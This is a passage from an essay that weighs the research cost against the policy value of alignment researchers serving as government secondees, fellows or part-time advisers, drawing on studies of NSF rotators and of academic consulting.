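NSF calls its borrowed academics rotators, and uses them far more than other American research agencies do. Between 2008 and 2017 it had 162 to 190 on loan at the end of each year, about 12 per cent of its workforce. A smaller group joined through a separate programme as temporary federal employees. They took unpaid leave from their universities, usually for a year, and were subject to government pay limits.

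Most rotators are programme directors, who find reviewers for grant proposals, run the review panels and recommend which proposals to fund. Some hold executive posts and set priorities for a whole area of science. These count as policy jobs because their main output is decisions, but a rotator spends much of her day reading about new research. She probably stays closer to her field than an adviser in a minister's office, so returning to research should be easier for her.

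NSF also lets rotators spend up to 20 per cent of their time on outside work such as their own research, according to Middleton's *Stepping into NSF*, a careers article in Physics Today. Rotators on loan from their home institutions can also take up to 12 paid trips back each year. A supervisor and the agency's personnel and legal staff must approve each research plan in advance, according to NSF's *Rotator Program*.

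A day a week is little time to run a laboratory. Before NSF limited the number of trips in 2017, more than 80 per cent of the academics on loan in the research scheme went home less than once a month, according to GAO. Middleton warns that theorists as well as experimentalists can struggle to keep a research group going, and that the two jobs together can easily take up evenings and weekends.

Even so, a day a week of research lowers the threshold noticeably. Suppose a researcher on a two-year secondment keeps a fifth of her research output, and her replacement supplies 30 per cent of the rest. With s at 0.6 and the usual return cost, the threshold falls from 1.94R to about 1.6R. But a guaranteed post to return to can increase what the field loses while she is away, because the university may hire someone to cover her teaching but not her research. In that case r is zero, and the threshold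 is about 2.2R even with the day a week.

### How many rotators go back

*Learning by Seconding* (Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein) reports that almost all rotators return to the university they came from. NSF's own *Rotator Study* (Freyman, 2022) says the "vast majority" do, but gives no figure. A few discover that they prefer government. NSF makes rotators wait a year between a loan under the Act and a permanent job at the agency, which gives them another reason to go home first.

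Professors who return to a university may do little research because they run a department or mostly teach. Rotators are also unusually likely to return. Those studied by Kolympiris and colleagues had earned their doctorates an average of 23 years before their assignments ended, and most had permanent university jobs. Middleton advises academics still working towards tenure not to go, and suggests going during a sabbatical or at the end of a career. The high return rate is therefore good evidence that secondment works for established professors, but poor evidence about recent graduates on fixed-term contracts.

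Nobody seems to have measured how much research rotators lose. Freyman used personnel records, which show who served and what they cost. The study did not report how rotators thought the job had affected their research, or compare their publications before and after it. NSF had 201 rotators on loan in the 2020 financial year. About 80 per cent of that year's assignments went to people from research-intensive universities, and all but six states were represented.

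The best available evidence comes from telephone interviews with ten rotators, from which Kolympiris and colleagues concluded that rotation mostly takes away from a person's own research, at least in the short term. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead because the rotators' output had fallen behind that of their departmental colleagues before they left for NSF. The 37 rotators in the sample had published slightly more than those colleagues earlier in their careers, but in the five years before leaving they published an average of 8.6 papers each, compared with 23.2 for the colleagues.

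The rotators' output had therefore dropped before they left. Comparing their later work with those five years would understate how much the assignment reduced their research if the drop was temporary, while comparing it with their best years would overstate the reduction if they had permanently turned to other things.

### Whether rotators improve the agency

In 2018, GAO found that NSF had not fully evaluated its rotator programmes. NSF had held focus groups with rotators and their supervisors, but had not assessed how the programmes contributed to its scientific mission, and GAO recommended that it do so. NSF officials said that rotators' contribution is hard to separate from that of permanent staff because they work alongside them in the same jobs.

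Freyman's 2022 study, written in response, mainly covers the diversity of rotators and their cost, neither of which shows whether rotators choose better research to fund. It found that from 2019 rotators cost less in salary and benefits than comparable federal employees, partly because NSF now required universities to pay 10 per cent. But the comparison leaves out living allowances and research travel, which came to $4.2 million in 2017, or about $26,000 per rotator, according to GAO's figures.

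The value of a rotator's policy work, P, is therefore still unknown. GAO's interviews suggest one way a short post can reduce it. A permanent programme director recalled a rotator who took an executive job without an experienced official as a partner. The rotator knew little about how NSF worked, which caused inefficiencies throughout the first year. NSF often pairs rotators with permanent staff, which should reduce this problem.

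If a researcher achieves only half as much as usual in her first year, a two-year post yields 1.5 years' worth of policy work, and the threshold rises from 1.94R to about 2.6R. For a four-year post it would be about 2.1R. The time lost to learning the job is a fixed loss, like L, so it favours longer secondments unless the extra years away make returning much harder.

### What colleagues gain when a rotator returns

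A returning rotator may help her colleagues. Kolympiris et al. tested this with a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same period. They measured how much NSF funding academics raised in the five years before a colleague left for the agency and in the five years after she returned.

The study started with 778 rotators but kept only 37, because it needed a long enough period before and after the assignment and detailed career histories for everyone in the rotator's department. It included only colleagues who had received no NSF money in the previous five years, on the assumption that they had the most to learn. It compared them with similar academics in departments that had no rotator but were similar in field, size and citation record. The strictest version compared 101 colleagues with 330 other academics.

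In the five years after the rotators returned, their colleagues raised an average of $201,505 each from NSF, compared with $69,169 each in the comparison group. The study's main estimate of the rotator's effect is about $138,000 per colleague.

Since everyone in the sample started with no recent NSF funding, the result depends heavily on how well the groups were matched. The groups had similar average publications, citations and experience. But a broader measure of imbalance, from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), fell only from 0.83 to 0.80 after matching, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. In a separate test that included academics with earlier NSF grants, Kolympiris and colleagues found no sign that the groups' funding had already been diverging.

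Most of the gain came in the second and third years after the rotator's return. In interviews, rotators said they had told colleagues which topics NSF wanted to fund, how to present a proposal and how the process worked. Six of the ten interviewed colleagues without previous NSF funding said the rotator had helped them, while all five with previous funding said they had not needed much help. The effect also grew by about $13,000 for each extra year the rotator had worked at the university before leaving. This suggests that rotators can pass on what they have learned more easily when they return to colleagues they know.

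Hoenen and Kolympiris (2020), in *The value of insiders as mentors*, studied people in their first faculty jobs. They followed 210 new assistant professors in 64 departments with a returning rotator and compared them with three other groups:

- 25 who had joined a department with a rotator but had not overlapped with her after her return
- 104 who had the same doctoral adviser as someone in the main group but worked in departments without a rotator
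- 60 who worked at the same universities as the main group but in different, comparable departments

Each group addresses a different objection. For example, shared advisers make it less likely that the rotators' departments had simply hired better-trained people. The main analysis was a regression on yearly funding, checked with a difference-in-differences comparison.

New professors who worked alongside a returned rotator raised about $200,000 more from NSF over the first two years, nearly half the size of a typical first grant. The gain was smaller in the comparison with people who had shared an adviser, and there was no clear effect beyond two years. Hoenen and Kolympiris suggest that people who had just won a grant were too busy to apply for another, and that the rotator's knowledge went out of date as NSF's priorities changed. (The detailed figures for both studies come from the accepted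 manuscripts. The published abstract of the second reports the same pattern without dollar amounts.)

### Why more grant money is not better research

These gains are in funding, and they come partly from knowing how the funder works. NSF has a limited budget, so when a rotator's colleague wins a grant, another applicant usually loses one. Hoenen and Kolympiris estimate that rotators' effect on junior colleagues accounts for about $49 million of NSF grants a year, or roughly 1 per cent of its research funding. NSF would presumably have spent that money on research anyway.

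Kolympiris et al. found that grants won by rotators' colleagues in 2009 led to about as many papers and citations as grants won by other researchers, with no statistically significant difference. This is evidence against favouritism. But if the extra grants funded work that was about as good as the work they displaced, science as a whole gained very little.

Rotators may also change what their junior colleagues study. The new professors became more likely to win small and medium grants but no more likely to win grants above $1 million, which Hoenen and Kolympiris describe as a "go-safe" approach. Hoenen and Kolympiris also found preliminary signs that rotators steered new colleagues towards topics that their part of NSF had recently funded. This could help a young researcher get tenure but make her work less original.

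An alignment researcher who returned from AISI would know what evidence officials find convincing in a safety case, and could help her colleagues design tests that a regulator can use. This could help the field more than advice on grants, but neither study measures anything like it. Her knowledge would probably also go out of date, perhaps faster than what researchers learned at NSF, because AI policy changes quickly.

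### Fellowships and people who already want to leave

Policy fellowships also bring scientists into government, but fellows usually have to arrange their own return to research. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies since 1973. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and Horizon places people who know about AI and other emerging technologies in government and think tanks. Many fellows in these programs have finished a degree or left a job and have no post to return to.

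The Jefferson Science Fellowship is more like a secondment. The State Department created it for tenured academics, who advise officials for a year while their universities keep paying them. Like rotators, these fellows have permanent jobs, and they can be expected to return for the same reasons.

The other three fellowships need their own evidence, because the return rate for tenured professors does not apply to people who have no job held for them. Even an accurate count of former fellows would not show how many left research because of the fellowship. A scientist who applies to spend a year in Congress may already have decided to change careers, in which case the fellowship might determine only where she goes next.

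Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better test than counting the fellows who leave research. The two groups should be fairly similar, since selection near the cut-off is imprecise. If 60 of 100 fellows have left research five years later, but so have 45 of the 100 applicants just below the cut-off, then the fellowship caused about 15 of the 60 departures.

A fellowship takes no research away from the field if the researcher would have left alignment anyway, however good her earlier papers were. But if she meant to stay and the fellowship changed her mind, the field loses the rest of her research career. A fellowship that mainly attracts people who have already decided to leave therefore gives the government technical advice while taking little research away from alignment.

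For an undecided researcher, a fellowship without a held post is a riskier trial than a secondment. In the earlier ten-year example, where a policy career was equally likely to go very well or achieve nothing, the expected gain was 3.7R if the researcher could always return. If she has only a 50 per cent chance of returning to research after two bad years, the expected gain falls to about 2.4R. In this example, an agreement with her old employer, made before she leaves, that she can return would be worth 1.3R to the field, more than a year of her research.

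### Barriers to return other than skill

A researcher whose old job is held for her is protected from changes in government as well as from her own mistakes. In May 2025, NSF planned to cut its temporary workforce from 368 people to 70 but meant to keep AI among its subjects, according to AIP's *The week of May 12 2025* (2025). E&E News' *NSF initiates more layoffs amid major agency shake-up* reported that the plan covered both borrowed academics and temporary staff whom NSF employed directly. A month earlier, *‘Handcuffed’: NSF travel freeze threatens to drive out talent* (Harvey and Hiar, 2025) had described a travel freeze that kept staff from some of their basic duties. If NSF ended an assignment early, an academic on loan would still have had her university salary, but someone who had resigned from an AI company to join the government would have had no such protection.

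A company could promise to take its researcher back, but in the United States that promise would limit what she could do in government. Federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars an official from working on matters that would affect the finances of an organisation she has arranged to join. If Anthropic kept a job open for her, she would normally have to stay out of decisions about Anthropic and perhaps some about its competitors, though these may be the decisions for which the government most needs her. Keeping her Anthropic shares would cause the same problem.

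If these restrictions removed a quarter of her useful policy work, the threshold for a two-year post would rise from 1.94R to about 2.6R. A promised job at a university or an independent non-profit would usually cause fewer conflicts. A company researcher might therefore do better to arrange her next job outside the companies she will oversee, even if she prefers to return to her old team.

Rules on research funding can also slow a return. While serving, a rotator can apply to NSF only to continue or extend work it has already funded, and the agency restricts applications to other federal funders. She can submit a new proposal the day after she leaves, but for a year somebody else has to negotiate with NSF on her behalf. Even if she applies immediately, she may wait months for a decision before she can hire anyone. Being short of staff would add to L even if her skills were intact.

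Restrictions on jobs after government service are usually less of an obstacle to research. American law permanently bars former officials from representing others to the government on specific matters they personally handled. Shorter bans cover some other matters, and senior officials face extra limits on contacting their old agency. These rules mostly cover attempts to influence the government, so a scientist who left AISI's American counterpart could generally join an AI company and run experiments, but she might not be allowed to argue the company's side to the government over an evaluation she had worked on.

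Britain's Business Appointment Rules can delay the start of a new job. Civil servants may need approval for outside work for one or two years after leaving, depending on their seniority, and the government can impose a waiting period or limit contact with officials. If a researcher had to wait three months without doing any research, L would rise by 0.25R and the threshold for a two-year post would rise to about 2.25R. The rules evidently did not keep Irving out of research for long, since he launched his non-profit the month after announcing his departure from AISI. A move to a company that AISI evaluates could be harder to get approved.

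Forfeiting equity, as Burns may also have had to do, discourages researchers from leaving a company more than from returning to one. Once a researcher has given up her unvested shares, staying in government will not recover them, and a company may offer her new ones to come back. That offer could draw her to a company even if a university or non-profit would give her more freedom to choose her research. The field would then get a researcher back, but perhaps not the independent work she would have done without that financial pressure.

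A gap in publications matters most for researchers who have not yet established a reputation. Hiring committees may know that a senior researcher spent two years reviewing safety cases, and former colleagues can vouch for her. A junior researcher with three papers and two years of confidential memos has much less to show. An evaluation institute could help by letting staff publish their methods, even when the results for a particular model must stay secret. If it publishes nothing, a good scientist may return with excellent experience that nobody outside government can assess.

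Access to models can also determine which research a researcher can resume. A scientist who leaves AISI for a university loses the institute's access to unreleased models, so she may have to abandon a project that depends on them. She could regain similar access by joining a company, but usually only to that company's models. Someone returning to theory, or to experiments on models with public weights, would lose much less. Before accepting a government post, a researcher should therefore ask whether she could continue the work elsewhere and which data, code and results she would be allowed to take with her.

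## Part-time advice by working researchers

A researcher who advises officials part-time keeps her research job, so she does not have to find a way back into research or rebuild her skills. But she loses research time and some of her concentration.

How much time a researcher gives up depends on the role. Reviewing a draft report for a ministry is a one-time task that may take two or three days. A member of an advisory panel reads papers and attends a few meetings a year. A researcher who spends a day a week inside an institute such as AISI can question its staff and may see confidential results. The chair of an international assessment supervises dozens of contributors and works in bursts before each deadline. A board member with safety duties at an AI developer has formal powers that advisers lack.

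### What one day a week has to achieve

When a researcher leaves for a full-time policy job, her employer can hire someone who makes up part of the lost research. If she instead advises for one day a week, she leaves no vacancy, so nobody makes up the lost time. Suppose she loses 20 per cent of her research output to the missing day and another 10 per cent to switching between two kinds of work. The total loss is then 0.3R a year.

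Let f be the value of her advice as a share of what she would achieve as a full-time official. If the runner-up for the advisory role would achieve 60 per cent as much as she does, her advice adds 0.4 × f × P, or 0.8f × R when P is 2R. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if f is at least 0.3 ÷ 0.8, so in a fifth of the time she would have to achieve at least 37.5 per cent of what she would as a full-time official.

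If she achieves only a fifth as much, P must exceed 3.75R, compared with 1.94R for the two-year post in the earlier example. Part-time advice therefore lets the researcher try policy work without giving up much, but it can be an inefficient use of her time.

The required value of f depends on how much research she loses and on the runner-up. The table keeps P at 2R.

| Research lost | s = 0.3 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.9 |
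|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (half a day, no switching loss) | 7% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 20% (one day, no switching loss) | 14% | 25% | 100% |
| 30% (one day, with switching loss) | 21% | 37.5% | 150% |

If the next-best adviser is nearly as good as the researcher, advising one day a week is almost never worthwhile. Given the loss from switching between research and advice, she would have to achieve more than a full-time official to justify it. An established panel with a long list of willing experts may have such a substitute available.

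An adviser can achieve 37.5 per cent as much as a technical official when a few technical questions account for most of the value of the job. Suppose 60 per cent of what the official achieves in a year comes from such questions, for example whether a safety case has a serious gap or where to set a computing-power threshold. The rest comes from daily work, such as drafting, negotiating with other departments and answering a minister's questions at short notice. An adviser who deals with three-quarters of the technical questions and none of the daily work achieves 45 per cent as much as the official. If officials consult her on only half the questions, she achieves 30 per cent as much and would do more good by staying in research full-time.

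A researcher who works part-time is much less useful in a job that is mostly daily work. A legislative aide who comes in only on Tuesdays will miss an amendment that the committee agrees to on Thursday.

Short reviews are easier to justify. With the same values of P and s, a review that takes three days away from research has to be worth 3.75 days of a full-time official's work. Correcting one badly worded definition before it becomes law could be worth far more than that.

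Advising part-time also suits a researcher whose colleagues depend on her, because they should lose very little if she is still in the laboratory four days a week.

### Whether advising reduces research output

No study seems to have measured how much research alignment researchers give up when they advise on policy part-time. The closest evidence comes from academics who consult alongside their research.

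In *The relationship between academic consulting and research performance*, Rentocchini, D'Este and colleagues studied 2,678 academics at five Spanish universities. They compared academics who had done consulting between 1999 and 2002 with similar colleagues who had not, then counted the papers each published in 2003 and 2004. The consultants published 1.5 to 1.8 fewer papers over those two years, compared with a sample average of six.

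Heavy consultants, those who earned more than the median consultant, accounted for nearly all of the difference. They published 2.9 fewer papers than academics who did no consulting, and about four fewer in engineering. Moderate consultants had no statistically significant shortfall in papers in any field tested.

These results don't show whether a day a week counts as moderate, because Rentocchini and colleagues measured consulting by income, and a well-paid professor could exceed the median with a few days' work. The researchers adjusted for official awards for past research, but they had no record of what each person had published before the study period. Academics whose research was already failing may have turned to consulting for the money, and the researchers accept that they cannot rule this out.

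A later German study, *What's the Price of Consulting?* (Fudickar, Hottenrott and Lawson, 2016), filled both gaps. It asked 951 academics what share of their working time they spent advising public bodies and private firms, and it took their earlier publications into account. Among those who kept publishing, spending more time on consulting did not significantly reduce the number of papers they published. The difference found in Spain may therefore partly reflect who becomes a consultant, though the two countries also have different rules and kinds of consulting.

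Advising public bodies seemed to reduce how often other researchers cited an academic's papers. An academic who spent 20 per cent of her time on public advice, instead of 7 per cent, received about 3.5 fewer citations per paper, a fall of 29 per cent from the average of 12. Fudickar and colleagues suggest that public advisers write more about particular local problems, which interest fewer researchers. An alignment researcher who starts writing about the wording of one country's rules could also be cited less, even if her papers become more useful to officials.

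Among academics who advised only public bodies, 19 per cent published nothing in the five years after the survey, compared with 12 per cent of those who did no consulting. After adjusting for other differences, Fudickar and colleagues still found that academics who consulted more were more likely to stop publishing, but the average effect was small. The estimate for public advice implies an increase of roughly two percentage points for a full day a week. Part-time advice may occasionally be the first step in a permanent move, so it can end up taking more than one day a week from research.

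Advising also took time mainly from research. The German academics who did some consulting spent about 47 per cent of their week on research, compared with 57 per cent for those who did none. The two groups' teaching time differed by only three percentage points. A researcher at a non-profit has no teaching to cut, so she would probably lose at least as much research time.

Advising for half a day a week may not reduce a researcher's output. Mitchell and Rebne (1995), in *The Nonlinear Effects of Teaching and Consulting on Academic Research Productivity*, analysed a 1980 survey of 5,605 American academics. With time spent on research and teaching held constant, each weekly hour of consulting was associated with 0.23 more publications over two years, up to about 3.5 hours a week. Consulting beyond that was associated with almost no further increase. Each weekly hour of research was associated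 with 0.17 more publications, however much research the person already did.

By these estimates, an academic who moved 3.5 hours a week from research to consulting would gain about 0.2 publications every two years, while one who moved eight hours would lose about 0.5, or 15 per cent of the sample's average. If a day a week of advising reduced research by only 15 per cent, the f required in the main example would fall from 37.5 to about 19 per cent, and an adviser would only need to match a full-time official's productivity per day.

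But the survey counted publications from the two years before it asked about working hours. Productive academics may have been invited to consult more often, without the consulting having helped their research. The turning point of 3.5 hours is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from zero to 4.5 hours. The evidence gives some support for keeping advice to half a day, but it is too weak to show that half a day will improve an alignment researcher's work.

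### How Yoshua Bengio makes room for both

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the most cited living scientist, has chaired the International AI Safety Report since November 2023. The report gives 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. He also directs research at LawZero, a non-profit developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system trained to judge whether statements are true instead of imitating what people would say.

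Bengio shares the work of writing the report with many others. According to *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), more than 70 experts contributed to the interim edition, with support from a dedicated team and a secretariat. A later edition (Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) had two lead writers, several chapter leads and a larger writing group. Sharing the work protects Bengio's research time, but the writers also have other work they could be doing. Maksym Andriushchenko, for instance, who led on a chapter, is a researcher at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. An estimate of the research time the report takes from the field should include the writers' hours as well as Bengio's.

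Neither Bengio nor the writers appear to have said publicly how much research they have given up to work on the report. In July 2024, Bengio told Pillay (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2024) that he was "continuing to do science", with his technical work now focused on safety. He was also spending a lot of time on regulation, talks, the media and meetings with governments, but he did not say how he divided his week.

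In March 2025, Yoshua Bengio stepped down as scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, to spend more time on safety research and international governance (Mila, 2025). He handed over the same role at IVADO, another Montreal organisation, that week for much the same reason, according to its announcement, *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025).

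This reduces the research lost to advising. If half of the day an adviser gives up would have gone to administration that somebody else can do, and the switching loss stays the same, her research falls by 20 per cent instead of 30. The required value of f drops from 37.5 to 25 per cent. But Laurent Charlin and Aaron Courville took over Bengio's two posts on an interim basis, which may have left them less time for their own research. A junior researcher usually has no management duties to hand over.

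An employer could relieve a researcher of other work to make time for policy advice. Some universities are redesigning their workload models to count time spent on policy advice, according to the Journal of Management Studies. But counting the hours will not protect her research unless the employer also cuts her teaching or committee work.

Bengio has continued to do research. In January 2026, he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism about solving the technical problem had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded that April, he described his recent work on turning Scientist AI from a system that only makes predictions into one that can also act. He might have done this work sooner without the report. Few researchers have their own organisation to carry out their ideas.

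Yoshua Bengio's advisory work has grown. In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel he co-chaired with the journalist Maria Ressa published its first report. His website also lists a seat on a separate UN scientific advisory board. Each role may look manageable by itself, but a researcher who accepts four roles that each take half a day a week has given up two days a week.

Less is known about how much time other part-time roles take. Irving still advises AISI, but *Reflections on AISI* does not give his hours. He already knows the staff and how the institute makes decisions, so a short call with him may be more useful than a day with a newcomer. Christiano attends the board of OpenAI's commercial arm as a non-voting observer, in addition to holding the board and committee seats that keep him out of CAISI's model evaluations. The OpenAI Foundation does not say how long these duties take.

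### The limits of outside advice

Officials can ignore an outside adviser. The influence of international assessments is further limited because neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel's report recommends policies. Mila explains that the UN panel avoided recommendations to keep its work from becoming politicised. Governments that disagree about regulation may be more willing to accept a shared account of the evidence, but someone inside each government still has to decide what to do about it.

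Broad membership has a similar drawback. After a meeting of experts in July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that including more groups in an assessment helps win political support but makes the work slower and its purpose less clear. A researcher on a panel of 40 may spend days agreeing on a paragraph that she could have explained to a minister in ten minutes.

Officials seem to value direct advice. Fudickar and colleagues cite a survey of more than 300 German civil servants and politicians. Of those who used academic knowledge, over 70 per cent found expert reports and personal contact with academics helpful, and they considered these more important than academic publications. The survey doesn't show that officials change their decisions because of the advice.

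Outside advisers also tend to hear about decisions late and without the confidential details. If Irving had not already joined AISI, for example, he might have seen the Seoul commitments only after the governments and companies had agreed on them. Giving an adviser a fixed day inside the institute, with the same access to documents as permanent staff, would reduce this problem. It would not help with decisions officials make between visits, unless they know the adviser well enough to call.

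An adviser may also favour her employer, even unintentionally. A company researcher who helps to write testing rules may think her own team's methods are the sensible standard, because she knows them best. If she stays out of decisions that affect her company, the government loses some of her advice. In the earlier example, if a third of the technical questions concern her employer and she stays out of them, f falls from 45 to 30 per cent, and the arrangement is no longer worthwhile. Advisers from universities and non-profits have fewer conflicts of this kind, though they may know less about how companies train and monitor their latest models.

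A part-time adviser still runs experiments, so her knowledge stays up to date, unlike that of an official who left research three years ago. This matters most when officials need a judgement about current systems, and much less when they need someone to guide a bill through a committee.

She can also stop easily, so advising one day a week is a useful trial if she is considering a full-time move. In the earlier ten-year example, a researcher who could return after two bad years in policy had an expected gain of 3.7R. Suppose she first advises one day a week and achieves a fifth of what she would as a full-time official. If one year is enough to show whether policy suits her, and she then either moves full-time or stops advising, the expected gain rises to about 3.9R. If she needs two years to find out, it falls to about 3.3R, because she has delayed a good policy career for too long. The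 trial therefore has to include the work she would do in the full-time job, since a year of reviewing technical drafts would not show her whether she can persuade a minister.
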